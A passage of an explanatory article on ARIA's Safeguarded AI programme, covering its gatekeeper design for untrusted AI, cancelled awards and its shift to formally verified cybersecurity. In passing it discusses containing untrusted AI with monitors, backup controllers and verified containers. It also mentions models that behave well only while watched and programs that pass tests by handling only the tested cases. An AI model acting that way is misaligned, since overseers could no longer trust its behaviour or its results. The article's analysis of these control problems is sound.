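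HASH therefore proposes a gradual path. A company first brings its data together, then documents how it makes decisions, then adds monitoring and prediction. An AI then recommends actions, with a person approving each one, and acts alone only in the final stage. HASH sells software for the first of these steps, so it has a commercial reason to put data first, but the interviews also support this order, since a world model can't be built without the data and the documented decisions.

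Even at the last step, the plan relies on escalation to a person and on human override, with no backup controller. That may be enough in many supply chains, where a decision about next month's orders can wait until morning. It is less adequate when a lorry's cargo is warming up at night. The existing procedure of quarantining and assessing the product would protect patients from spoiled medicine. But some new therapies consist of a patient's own cells, so there is no other batch to use if staff have to throw one away.

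The potential savings are large. The SAILS team cites an industry estimate that temperature problems cost drug companies more than $35 billion a year. Ink & Switch, a software research lab, repeats the figure in a notebook and argues there that supply chains suit the approach well. However, the estimate covers current losses, and nobody has measured how much of them a gatekept AI would prevent. The SAILS team planned its first pilots with multinational firms for 2026.

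| Output | What it is | Backup controller? |
|---|---|---|
| The common modelling language | Mathematics, still in progress | Could describe one |
| Capucci and Myers's rule for combining proofs | A theorem | Could help to verify one |
| Petrinaut | A tool for drawing and simulating models | No |
| SAILS process library and artificial data | Models and test data | No |
| SAILS pilots | Planned trials with companies | No, a person can override the AI |

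### November 2025: the machine-learning award

On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same. He now expected many of the skills the award was supposed to develop to appear soon in general-purpose models "by default", without ARIA's money.

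The decision was quick. Applications for the main award were about to close when Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop right away. Dalrymple agreed that they should, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

A rough calculation shows why a specialised system seemed a poor investment. By METR's estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 89 days. Suppose the £18 million had produced a system that could handle modelling tasks three times as long as the best general model could. At that rate, general models would catch up in

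$$89 \times \log_2 3 \approx 141 \text{ days},$$

or less than five months. METR mostly measures software tasks, so progress in writing world models may be slower. But the lead would have to be very large to last until the programme ended.

ARIA also required the award's winner to have strong governance and security, because in the original workflow a powerful, untrusted AI would have produced controllers and proofs inside a secure environment. A better general model can write better proofs, but it doesn't provide that environment. A checker still catches invalid proofs regardless of their source, so the main loss is in how well people can contain the AI and how far they can trust its help with the specifications.

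ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple expected AI companies to train their models on them, because a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. A program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case. Better models would then make the tools more useful. This approach seems likely to work for proof-writing, although it helps the developers of unrestricted AI just as much.

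### Early 2026: dangerous AI was already for sale

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications area, which was meant to cover deployment in physical systems. Existing teams would finish their first-phase projects, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA again pointed to the speed of AI progress, which this time had undermined the demonstration's purpose. It was meant to offer a safer alternative to the general-purpose chat interface through which companies sell their models. That strategy assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available. Dalrymple had argued on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that if they held such a model back, a gatekept version would be the only way to earn money from it. ARIA now considered the assumption about availability false. A developer has much less reason to build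 a gatekeeper when customers can buy access to the same model without one.

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser and handed the programme to Ammann, who had helped run it since before it began. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who had defended probabilistic guarantees against Dickson's criticism, is now the programme's science and technology lead. The agency also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme on verified software.

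According to the Center for Humane Technology, Dalrymple started his own alignment initiative in April 2026. His views had changed a great deal. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* quotes him describing his former self as "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys" and describes his new interest in moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. A post on his ideas, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, reports that he increasingly hopes some current AI systems are already aligned enough to work with as partners.

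If he is right, gatekeepers matter less, because they are designed for systems that nobody can trust. But in 2024 he warned that a system might behave well only while it is being watched. That warning applies here too, because people's impression that a model has good values comes from watching how it behaves. ARIA does not mention his hope in either of its explanations for the changes, so it may have had little to do with them.

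### May 2026: cybersecurity first

Ammann's new thesis for the programme, which ends in late 2027, has two areas, tools and applications. She says she rewrote the plan because AI is progressing quickly and because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, whether or not anyone restricts it.

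Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and results arrive quickly. In the November interview, Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send commands over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. AI is enabling more people to carry out skilled attacks there.

A firewall is also a gate, so it is worth comparing with ARIA's original one. Suppose it sits between a control centre and a substation. A simple specification might be that for every message $m$,

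$$\mathrm{forwarded}(m) \Rightarrow \mathrm{signed}(m) \wedge \mathrm{new}(m).$$

The firewall forwards a message only if the control centre signed it and it isn't a copy of an earlier one. A firewall that blocks everything would meet this rule, so the specification must also require that genuine messages get through. Whether the rule holds depends on the firewall's code and on assumptions about the hardware and the cryptography, so nobody has to model the wind, the power lines or the people who use the electricity.

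That makes the proof far more achievable than one about a grid, but it also limits how useful the proof is. If an AI dispatcher in the control centre signs a command that will black out a city, the firewall forwards it, even though the original gatekeeper was supposed to stop such a command.

ARIA opened a call for such projects on 20 May 2026. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which sets out ARIA's case, asks whether AI-written proofs could support an effort to secure critical systems on the scale of the Y2K repairs. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* puts the budget at £20 million, with £2.5 to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams. The teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their ambitions as AI improves, and a separate team attacks each system they verify. The attacks are necessary because even a correct proof covers only the threats that its authors wrote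 down.

ARIA chose eight projects and gave them £22 million. Its article about them is dated 29 October 2026 in *All Insights*. Their targets range from software that confines AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The confinement software is closest to the programme's original purpose, since a verified container could limit which files and networks an untrusted agent can reach, although it would not check whether the actions it permits are safe. In December 2026, ARIA was still accepting applications, which it reviews every quarter.

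### What is left of the gatekeeper

The gatekeeper remains one possible application. Ammann's thesis still describes automated systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. A certificate would cover how all three behave together, including their performance. Black-box Simplex guarantees safety but not performance, so a car that stops and never moves again would still meet its guarantee.

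She also describes a more modest version, in which a planning tool gives people recommendations with proofs. This is close to what many SAILS interviewees asked for. It needs no automatic fallback, as long as people have time to decide and can do the job without the tool.

Energy, transport and medical devices come later on the list of applications, after concurrent software and hardware. This order makes technical sense because a team that has already verified a controller's code and the chip it runs on has fewer assumptions left when it turns to the physical system. But the programme ends in late 2027 and may not have time to reach the later applications.

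### Was the problem feasibility or timing?

ARIA hasn't claimed that gatekeepers are impossible. The cancellation of the machine-learning award is, if anything, a mildly encouraging sign that they are feasible, since it reflects a belief that AI will be able to write models and proofs sooner than Dalrymple had thought. Hope for an international agreement was lost for political reasons, which would have been a problem even for a perfect gatekeeper.

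The cancelled deployment phase is harder to classify. ARIA again said that AI had advanced too fast. Because the phase never took place, it produced no evidence on whether a gatekept AI can beat existing operations. Dalrymple also preferred information technology because feedback there is much faster. This is partly an admission about feasibility, since a world model of a drug supply chain that takes years of interviews, new sensors and negotiations with suppliers may be possible in principle but arrive too late to matter. The SAILS findings suggest that faster AI will shorten only some of this work, because AI can read documents and draft equations in minutes but can't make a supplier share its data.

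These are also ARIA's own explanations, and a funding agency would naturally prefer to say that the world moved faster than expected, rather than that its original goal was too hard. Both could be true. An attempt to finish a physical application, with its refusals, fallbacks and savings recorded, would provide better evidence.

The new plan has its own timing risk. It relies on general-purpose models from AI companies to do most of the modelling and proving. Ammann says it is an open question whether these models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. She also leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027. A team that started then would have less than a year to build a gatekept system before the programme ended, so the most realistic chance of a physical demonstration within the programme is probably an extension for one of the first-phase teams.
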